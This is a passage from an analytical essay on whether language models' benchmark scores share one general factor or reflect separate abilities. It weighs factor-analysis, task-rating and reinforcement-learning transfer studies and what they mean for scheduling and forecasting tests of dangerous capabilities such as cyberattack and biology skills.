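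Dangerous skills draw on the same abilities as legitimate work. Finding a security flaw requires reading code closely, as does fixing an ordinary bug. Reasoning training could also improve both, because a model that learns to check its steps and recover from mistakes can do so in a cyberattack as well as in a mathematics problem. If so, a developer would find it hard to make a model much better at legitimate work without also improving its dangerous skills.

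Ilić and Gignac favour a version of this explanation. They suggest that models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information and solving problems, but leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or accumulated expertise. Ren and colleagues emphasise scale more. They cite the "Bitter Lesson", an argument that methods able to use more computing power tend to outperform others in the long run. They expect scale to improve results on benchmarks that correlate closely with the general score, though not always to solve the underlying problem.

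Kearns regards the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for model size, and built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, which then influence its benchmark scores. The dominant factor disappears in this analysis, and the remaining capabilities predict unseen benchmarks better than the capabilities derived from observational scaling laws.

The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, explains only part of the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the two, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. In the later version of the Ren paper, the chat model Llama-3 8B had a general score of 1.10, while Falcon 40B, which has about five times as many parameters, scored 0.54. Training compute is a better predictor because it also reflects how much text the developer trained the model on.

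A factor that mostly reflects compute can still be useful to forecasters. It will keep predicting dangerous skills as long as developers turn compute into different capabilities in roughly the same proportions. If a company devoted much of its compute to training for security work, its models could have stronger cyber skills than earlier models with the same general score. The correlations, which release order also inflates, don't show how likely this is, because skills could rise together by their nature (what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation) or because companies have chosen to improve them all at once (the "contingent" explanation).

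### Using a cheap score to schedule expensive tests

A developer can use the general score to decide when a model needs a full test for dangerous capabilities, and then rely on the result of that test. For this purpose, the score only has to be accurate enough to identify models that are far below the threshold.

A rough general score can require very few questions, because questions that are far too easy or too hard for a model add little information about it. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* uses methods from human testing and results from 591 models to reduce three benchmarks to about 60 questions each. One of them, HellaSwag, has 10,042 questions in the version Ilić and Gignac used.

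Suppose a developer wants to run an uplift trial before any model can solve half the tasks on a dangerous-domain benchmark with a difficulty of 150. If general scores always predicted performance in the domain exactly, the developer could wait until a model's general score reached 150. If past models have done up to 9 points better in the domain than their general scores predicted, the developer could allow for this by running the trial when a model reaches 141. With general scores rising 14 points a year, the trial would take place about eight months earlier. Setting the trigger too low wastes some money on tests, but a developer that used the score instead of the tests could miss the capability altogether.

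Regulators and developers have used general triggers of this kind, although the best-known ones rely on compute instead of benchmark scores. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from other sources.

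Compute has a 0.96 correlation with the general score, so it looks like a good substitute, and a developer knows its planned compute before training starts. But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a model trained two years later could match an earlier one with 1/36 of the compute. A benchmark score would reflect that improvement, so it is the better trigger once a model exists.

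Ren and colleagues also want developers to keep running dangerous-capability tests that closely follow the general score, because they show how the risk grows with scale. That seems methodologically right to me, because each test also provides a new residual, which shows whether the safety margin is still wide enough. The main weakness of a general trigger is that it can miss specialised models. A small model trained heavily on software exploits could be dangerous with a general score well below 141.

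### The quarter that the factor leaves out

A factor that accounts for 75% of the variance leaves 25% unexplained, and that could be enough for a model to cross a risk threshold unpredicted. The errors are larger than 25% suggests because typical error depends on the square root of the unexplained variance. A model's score on an average benchmark will typically differ from the prediction by half a standard deviation.

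Suppose a danger threshold lies two standard deviations above the average model, and a new model's general score predicts a result of 1.5. If prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model has a 16% chance of crossing the threshold. With ten such models from different developers and independent errors, the chance that at least one crosses it is 82%. A regulator worried about the first dangerous model therefore has to plan for the model that most exceeds its prediction.

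The share of variance that the general factor leaves unexplained also varies between benchmarks. The loadings reported by Haznitrama and colleagues imply that it is 11% on GPQA Diamond, 30% on Terminal-Bench and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam. For a new test of a dangerous capability, the share could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

The general factor probably accounts for less than 75% of the variance among the best models. The 156 models include both weak and strong ones, so they differ widely in general capability. If the leading models vary only half as much on the general factor, its variance falls to a quarter, from 75 units to about 19. If the other 25 units stay the same, the factor accounts for only about 43% of the variance among those models.

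Supporters of a single score can reasonably reply that some of the residual is random error or a quirk of the test's format, neither of which makes a model more dangerous. Over several years, general capability may also rise so much that a residual of ordinary size changes the date of a dangerous capability by only months. This defence works for long-range planning if residuals don't grow, but it is much less reassuring for a developer deciding whether to release a model whose predicted score is just below the threshold.

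## The case that separate abilities need separate forecasts

Scores in specific domains will move further from what a general score predicts if developers can improve one ability without improving the others much. Researchers who think this is possible agree that most scores have risen together, but they attribute this to companies working on all the abilities at once. They expect the scores to diverge when companies start to prioritize different abilities. On this view, forecasters have to test models on cyberattack tasks to predict cyberattack ability, fit a trend to the results, and watch what developers are training the next models to do.

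### A component that sorts models by developer

Some of the evidence comes from the benchmark scores behind the ECI. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a PCA on those scores when the index covered 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models.

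The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Twelve benchmarks, with weights from 0.19 to 0.30, made up 80% of the total. They ranged from graduate science and mathematics to programming and games. Burnham read this component as general capability.

In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise. These seven benchmarks account for over 80% of the second component's weight:

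| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
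| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first read the component as skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague said it was Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Burnham named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini were both at the low end, so it doesn't measure how good a model is overall.

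The four benchmarks with positive weights most closely resemble an autonomous cyberattack. None of them is among the twelve that dominate the general component, so a score built mainly from those twelve could be a poor guide to this kind of work. However, Haznitrama and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench, which is also agentic, followed their single factor fairly closely.

Burnham says the second component isn't very significant statistically. He also filled in missing scores using those of the most similar models, which may have exaggerated the component. The most similar models often come from the same company, so this method could make a company's models look more alike than they are. But the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and random noise would be unlikely to put five models from one company at one end and five from a rival at the other.

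### Deep or contingent

Burnham offers two explanations for the large general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. The scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund work on all of those abilities.

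AI abilities have sometimes developed separately and sometimes improved together. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early language models improved at many language tasks at once.

Scores in different subjects can rise together even if the abilities behind them are separate. Suppose a company's models gain ten points in programming, biology and mathematics with each release. One improving ability could produce those gains, and so could three separate teams with equal budgets. Principal component analysis would find a single component in both cases. We could tell them apart only if the company moved the biology team's budget to programming. Biology scores would then keep rising with the rest if one ability was driving the gains, but would stall if the gains depended on each team's work.

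Burnham takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and without a similar effort in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. He thinks the money developers spend on specialised training data is stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy tasks for particular industries if general progress produced the same skills anyway. Even that isn't conclusive, since tasks bought for one industry could also improve other skills.

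Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure models haven't trained on it, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. A strong correlation would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell what would be unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would make the well-known ones a biased sample. The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models are roughly the right kind of test, but the near-zero correlation is weak evidence with so few models.

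In a contingent world, capabilities could still all keep rising if developers had the money and training data to improve each one. But in that world, Burnham writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." A forecaster would then have to ask who is paying for a dangerous skill. Many customers want a model that finds security flaws in their own software, and the same model can find them in someone else's. Demand for help with growing viruses is much smaller, although drug companies may pay for closely related laboratory skills.

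### Three factors, then eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. They chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which balances better fit against added complexity. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, lower than in the later data sets that pointed to one factor.

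The three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension covers tasks such as answering questions about a passage. Language modelling here means predicting the next word of ordinary text. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a model's comprehension would account for only about a quarter of the variation in its reasoning.

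Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues conclude that improving one ability might impair another. But language modelling is a special case because instruction training deliberately moves a model away from predicting raw text, so the result doesn't show that a developer could as easily trade ability in biology for ability in programming.

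The three-factor model also fit the data poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.61, against the 0.95 that Ilić and Gignac aimed for. The sample had only 29 language models, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from so small a sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with few models, and found the same three kinds of ability.

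Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, had more data, with 60 models tested on 44 tasks. They kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, the rule that misfired in the example of the metal boxes, and also required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. This gave eight:

- general language understanding
- fine-grained inference and bias
- reading long documents
- following instructions
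- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

All eight factors reappeared nearly unchanged when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, and removing any one task changed them even less. When they used six or seven factors instead, some of the skills merged or disappeared. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the correct number, and a few of the factors are weak. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgement is only 0.38, so that factor shares about 14% of its variance with the test that reflects it best.

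Chatbot Arena rates models by having visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Across 13 models, the average of eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. The skill scores were more useful for telling similarly rated models apart. For example, two models with Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316 had clearly different strengths.

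Neither analysis bears directly on cyberattacks or laboratory work. The tasks that define the factors mostly test language, knowledge and reasoning, and none requires a model to carry out a long job with tools.

The ADeLe Team, which promotes an alternative to factor analysis, thinks the factor counts disagree mainly because the researchers studied different generations of models and too narrow a range of tests. A factor can appear only where models differ, so the analysis misses an ability that nearly every model in the sample has or nearly every model lacks. A dangerous skill that no model has yet cannot show up as a separate factor, so finding a single factor today is weak evidence about how that skill will develop.

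### Rating the tasks instead of comparing the models

The alternative to a general score is to start with what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for this, which run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven measure demands such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The method is called ADeLe, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

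GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of these questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels the five people agreed on.

To measure one of a model's abilities, such as knowledge of natural science, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the demand for that ability. They calculate the share the model solves at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, this used 3,785 questions and gave a natural-science ability of 4.3. Repeating this for every scale gives the model's ability profile. Adding other models to the study can shift an ECI score or a factor, but it doesn't change this profile.

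A profile can also explain a failure. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale, even though it has ability to spare on the third.

The profiles of 15 models give some support to the idea that abilities are separate. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length improved at mathematics, logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's beliefs. If this holds more widely, developers can improve a model in at least two partly independent ways, and a dangerous skill that relies on specialist knowledge may respond to different investments from one that relies on reasoning.

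To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model, rather than simply comparing the two profiles. Each statistical model used the language model's past successes and failures to learn which combinations of demands the language model could handle. They measured accuracy by how often a question the language model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

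On new questions from familiar tasks, the average was 0.84. It fell to 0.81 with whole tasks withheld from the training data, and to 0.75 with whole benchmarks withheld. A version of Llama fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on withheld tasks. The demand ratings also gave realistic probabilities, with average errors of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on withheld benchmarks.

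*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That number appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's score on withheld tasks was 0.85.

ADeLe could help with a test of a dangerous capability that no model has passed. A general score can't be used to tell how hard such a test is until some models start to succeed, but a rater can judge its demands in advance. ADeLe's accuracy on withheld benchmarks is the relevant measure here, and it dropped most for reasoning models, which are the closest to today's leading systems. The questions were also all text, and little in them resembled an agent's work.

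The predictions are for models that the researchers had already tested, so a forecaster would still need a trend for each ability to predict what next year's model will do. Six of the 18 scales predicted success nearly as well as the full set, so the scales don't prove that models have 18 abilities that developers can train separately.

### How far specialised training carries over

Developers can use reinforcement learning with automatic checks to directly improve a model's abilities in one domain. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. This method suits software security because a program can check whether an exploit worked, whereas checking a laboratory protocol usually requires a laboratory. How far a developer could push one domain ahead of the others depends on how much the gains carry over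 to skills outside the training tasks.

A small amount of such training can produce large gains near the target. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. The reward was the share of requirements that the model met, and it dropped to zero if the model broke a feature that already worked. The trained model improved on all six benchmarks they tried:

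| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The SWE-Marathon result is very rough because it reflects only five tasks solved out of 20 instead of one. Scores on the first three benchmarks are nearer the middle of the range, so their gains can be compared with general progress. If each benchmark had a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale, the gains would equal about 2, 5 and 8 points. At the frontier's recent pace, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 gain from one short training run would equal nearly seven months of general progress.

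All six benchmarks test programming or command-line work, so the experiment can't show whether the model improved more in that domain than in others. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they had an interest in a good result. They think the model learned habits that help it finish a job, such as covering every requirement and checking its own work, more than new knowledge. In their group's earlier research, training a model on office work with no programming tasks raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

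Researchers who tested models further from the training domain found much less carry-over. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it.

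The 18 models came from different developers with different methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on other subjects that require specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics improved programming, and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the specialist subjects did improve mathematics and programming.

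*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar unevenness. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other domains, but they improved at logic, simulation and work with tables mainly when trained on those tasks themselves. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other domains raised scores considerably less on the harder benchmarks. This weakens the case for forecasting dangerous capabilities from general training, since they tend to be among the harder tasks in a domain.

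Two studies found that gains from some kinds of training carry over more broadly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates minimum levels of performance that hold with high probability. Training on mathematics raised that minimum in every other domain tested, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning, but training on database queries lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Open-ended answers improved only with that kind of scoring, and they improved more when the training requests were more open-ended.

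These results fit neither of Burnham's worlds exactly. Some training helps well beyond its own subject, but the gains are usually largest in mathematics and programming. If the same holds at the frontier, heavy training on programming would also raise cyber skills but do less for biology, which has more in common with medicine. A general score that rose mainly because of programming and mathematics would then rise faster than biological skill. However, none of these experiments tested a dangerous capability, and most of the models were small, apart from Mehta and colleagues' trillion-parameter model. Larger models might generalise better, and leading developers train on many domains at once, which makes the effect of any one domain hard to isolate.

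### How much a developer's profile matters

Supporters of a single score can accept that companies have different strengths but argue that these differences are small compared with the general trend. In Epoch AI's data, one component explained half the variance, and the next was barely distinguishable from noise. Larger models tended to be better at all three abilities that Burnell and colleagues identified, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.70 between each ability and the logarithm of model size. At the current pace, a steady 5-point lead in agentic work would mean reaching a given level only about four months sooner.

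Separate forecasts are also less precise, because the general score averages over many benchmarks while a dangerous domain may have only two or three good tests. If each estimate of a model's cyber capability has a typical error of 5 points, the measured gain between two models released a year apart has a typical error of about 7 points, half of a normal year's general progress. With so little data, a trend fitted to cyber results alone could easily be less accurate than the general score's trend. A forecaster could reasonably begin with the general trend and give more weight to the domain's own trend as results accumulate.

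This defence depends on companies' profiles staying much as they are. If a developer added 8 points of specialised skill every year, like the gain estimated for Terminal-Bench 2.1, after three years its models would be 24 points ahead of a forecast based on the general trend. That lead is equivalent to more than a year and a half of general progress.

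## The case that the common factor reflects time and benchmark choice

Some researchers suspect that much of the common factor comes from the choice of models and benchmarks rather than from what models can do. A sample that spans several years includes weak old models and strong new ones, which are often larger and do better at nearly everything. Almost any two skills will correlate in such a sample, even if they are unrelated.

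### Skills that share only a calendar

Suppose that a model's cyber skill and its biology skill follow the same time trend and are otherwise unrelated:

cyber = T + e₁

biology = T + e₂

T depends only on the release date and has a variance of 1 across the sample. The e's are independent of the date and of each other, and each has a variance of 0.25. Each skill therefore has a total variance of 1.25. The skills share only the variance from T, so they correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.8. Once the analyst subtracts T, only the e's are left, and the correlation is 0.

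Three skills of this kind would produce exactly the table from the earlier PCA example, with a first component that explains 87% of the variance. A reader couldn't tell from that table that the "general factor" was release date. The correlation between skills would also depend on how many years the sample covered. Halving the time span would reduce the variance of T to a quarter of its value and the correlation to 0.5, and among models released on the same day the correlation would be 0.

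In this example, the date accounts for 80% of the variance in biology skill, while cyber skill accounts for only 64%, so a forecaster would predict biology skill better from the date than from cyber scores. Cyber scores would not help a testing body decide which of this month's models to examine first for biological risk. But someone who forecast next year's biology skill by extending the trend could still be right.

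Date adjustment subtracts the part of real benchmark scores that release date predicts, then re-estimates the common factor. The factor usually shrinks but does not disappear. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), its share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

### Adjusting for model size

Model size, like release date, can create the false appearance of a common factor. Kearns looked for this effect in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran identical tests on openly available models. He used the results of 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The questions cover skills such as detecting sarcasm, formal logic and tracking shuffled objects.

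The rank correlations between the 19 tasks ran from 0.11 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve predicting each task's score from the logarithm of the number of parameters, and correlated what the curves left unexplained. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a total of 19, so most of the common variation remained. Adjusting for training compute, a better measure of scale, might have removed more.

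An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns calls the factor a proxy for size, but this seems too strong because more than half of the variation has some other source.

His alternative, in which size influences the capabilities behind the scores, is the "structured capabilities model". He also transforms the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the way scores flatten near 100%. The three largest capabilities then hold 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance:

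- The first improves early as models grow, and it matters most for counting objects and reading dates.
- The second improves later and matters for sarcasm and judgements about causes.
- The third appears mostly in the largest models, on tasks with many steps to keep track of.

Kearns credits the change to his treatment of size, but transforming the scores was enough on its own to break up the dominant factor. When he fitted a version with the transformed scores and no information about size, its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. All three capabilities in the structured model also still rise with size, so a single score would capture a good part of each.

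The prediction test is more relevant to forecasting. Kearns withheld one task at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how scores depend on those capabilities, and then predicted the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Components from observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
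| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The evidence that Kearns's structured model predicts better than the PCA method is weak. It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a fair coin would do at least that well 18% of the time. Its advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about the timing of events. Both methods did much better than parameter count alone, so a model's performance on other tasks provides information that its parameter count does not.

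### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer worked with far fewer models but had their release dates. Of his 39 models, only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance among those 19. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark.

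When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each of five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.71. He compares this with 0.82, but he also gives 0.82 as the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90% on five benchmarks implies a mean correlation of about 0.87, so time probably accounted for more of the correlation than his comparison suggests.

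Krakauer also split the models by period, leaving out the science benchmark so that he could keep 22 of them:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With the science benchmark included, each of the two middle periods has seven models, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%. According to Krakauer, the common factor was strongest when every company was training larger models on more text, and it weakened when companies began to specialise in reasoning, tool use and code. If he is right, a general score predicted any particular skill better in 2023 than it does now.

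He argues that the time trend can't explain this decline, because the models within a period came out only months apart. But the period with stronger correlations lasted 13 months, and the one with weaker correlations lasted six. As in the cyber and biology example, a longer period would produce higher correlations even if nothing about the models had changed. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores have less room to differ near the top of a benchmark.

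These samples are too small to settle the question. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 among seven models is compatible with one from about −0.05 to 0.96. The evidence is weaker still for the last period, which has only four models and a first component that explains 64% of the variance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relation between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about once in twenty tries. Chance would produce that result more often with four models, so the 64% is compatible with a strong common factor, a weak one or none.

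Krakauer found a significant break in early 2024 (p = 0.004) by adding the models one at a time and recalculating the first component. But consecutive values in that sequence differ by only one model, and Krakauer cautions that the test does not separate a time trend from a change in structure. The first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout.

In each of the two middle periods, the first component was larger than in almost all of the shuffled tables. Models released fairly close together therefore still tend to do well on most benchmarks or poorly on most of them, which a time trend spanning several years can't explain.

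Krakauer also concludes that skills trade off against one another once the general factor is accounted for, which would matter for dangerous capabilities if true. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Most of this effect comes from the removal itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to sum to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation about −0.25 even in random data. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their sign, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming.

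### How benchmarks enter and leave the table

Benchmark designers aim for tasks that current models fail and later models might solve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises them to start with a benchmark on which the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, and calls a new benchmark dead if the top model already scores 80%. Kearns's data came from this kind of selection. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks chosen from 204, and includes only tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater.

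Benchmarks fall out of use once they saturate, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as no longer reliably separating the best models. The Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers closed it entirely in March 2025 because its six benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and agentic skills that newer models had gained.

The resulting table consists largely of benchmarks whose scores were rising at the time. With a slope of 0.1, a benchmark score takes about 44 ECI points to go from 10% to 90%, or roughly three years at the frontier's recent pace. Any two benchmarks in use during the same three years will probably both be rising, so their scores will correlate. A skill at which models were not improving would barely show up in the data, since nearly every model would score close to zero and developers would have little reason to report it.

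Tests of dangerous capabilities are chosen differently from ordinary benchmarks. A government tests whether a model can help someone grow a virus because the harm would be severe, even if no model is close to being able to. High correlations among ordinary benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about such a test than they would be if the benchmarks were a random sample of everything a model might do.

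Developers also train for the benchmarks that everyone reports. Krakauer points out that this feedback loop has no equivalent in psychologists' studies of people. If every company works on the same public tests, those scores will rise together, and a general score built from them will overstate progress on anything the companies neglect. Benchmark questions can also get into the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites two studies in which OpenAI's models did better on benchmarks that predated them than on newer ones, after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

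Two recent checks found no clear sign that exposure to test tasks during training raised scores. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published research findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the models' training data ended. The agents had no consistent advantage on the older tasks, though the researchers call the comparison coarse. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, compared 46 tasks released in October 2025 with 38 released in April 2026. If exposure helped, newer models should have gained more on the October tasks. The gain on the October tasks minus the gain on the April tasks was +2.9 percentage points for GPT models, +0.7 for Claude, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The interval for the overall difference was wide and included zero.

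These checks test for leaked tasks. They would not show whether a company had bought thousands of similar tasks to train on, because that would raise scores on old and new versions alike. Such training also produces real skill, at least at that kind of task, so it distorts a general score less than memorised answers would.

Scoring methods could also add to the common factor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that several of the benchmarks it examines use the same language model as a judge, so part of their correlation may reflect how that judge scores answers. A model that writes in a style the judge scores highly would gain on all of these benchmarks, but not on a cyber test that checks whether an exploit runs.

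### Whether the points are equal steps

The distances between models on the general scale also depend on assumptions. The ECI formula gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, varying only its position and steepness, so an improvement from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is worth as many points as one from 50% to 73%. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and put the models in nearly the same order, but it would space them differently.

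Suppose the best models of three successive years score 130, 140 and 150. One could replace these scores with 1, 2 and 4, so that every ten points doubles the number, and reshape the benchmark curves to match. The predicted benchmark scores would stay the same, but progress that looked steady on the first scale would appear to speed up each year on the second.

The choice of scale affects forecasts. If next year's gain equals this year's, the next model reaches 160 on the first scale. On the second it reaches 6, which corresponds to 156 on the first. For a dangerous-capability test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the forecast is 73% using the first scale and 64% using the second. The following year, the forecasts are 88% and 73%.

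A forecaster can handle this in practice by using whichever scale has shown the most regular trend. If the ECI has risen in a straight line for two years, that is some reason to extend the line, whether or not each point represents the same amount of capability. Someone who saw 1, 2 and 4 would extend the doubling instead.

Claims about the size of a gap or how much progress has sped up are harder to defend. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that the median academic paper evaluating language models tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best then available, which it describes as 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The papers would still lag behind the frontier if the ECI scale were spaced differently, but the ratio could change.

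Some of the measured acceleration since 2024 may also come from a change in benchmarks. Reasoning models arrived around then, and if benchmark makers responded with harder tests of mathematics and programming, the general score may have given more weight to what these models did best.

### What a forecaster can still use

Adjusting for date removes real gains in ability along with coincidental correlation. Later models benefit from newer data, better algorithms and more training after the initial text prediction, so the part of the scores that follows the date "contains real progress", as Zhu puts it. In the cyber and biology example, the correlation fell to zero once the trend was removed, but it would also have done so if T had been a single general ability that developers improved at a constant rate. The result shows that the two skills have nothing in common apart from the trend, but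 it doesn't show what the trend is.

A forecaster can extend the shared trend whether it comes from one ability, larger training runs or companies funding every skill at once, as long as the cause continues. If developers stopped working on biology while general scores kept rising, the error in the biology forecast would grow by a year's worth of progress every year.

There is little point in computing a general score if release date alone predicts a dangerous capability equally well. Krakauer's adjusted figures suggest that the score adds information beyond release date on ordinary benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.71, a model that is one standard deviation above the level expected for its release date on one benchmark will on average be 0.71 standard deviations above it on another. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, the score would help a testing body decide which of several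 new models to examine first.

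## Statistical tests of whether one factor fits the scores

Researchers have found one, three and eight factors in language models' scores, partly because they counted in different ways. Most of their methods are structural tests, which look for the set of abilities that best explains the correlations between benchmarks. In a predictive test, researchers withhold some scores and check whether several factors predict them better than one factor does. The two kinds of test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scores, and the predictive result is more useful for forecasting.

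### Counting the factors

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The line usually falls steeply and then levels off, and the analyst keeps the components before the bend. In Zhu's table of 12 benchmarks, the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance and the line bends immediately after it. Analysts can disagree about where a gentler bend is, and a very large first component makes the rest of the line look flat.

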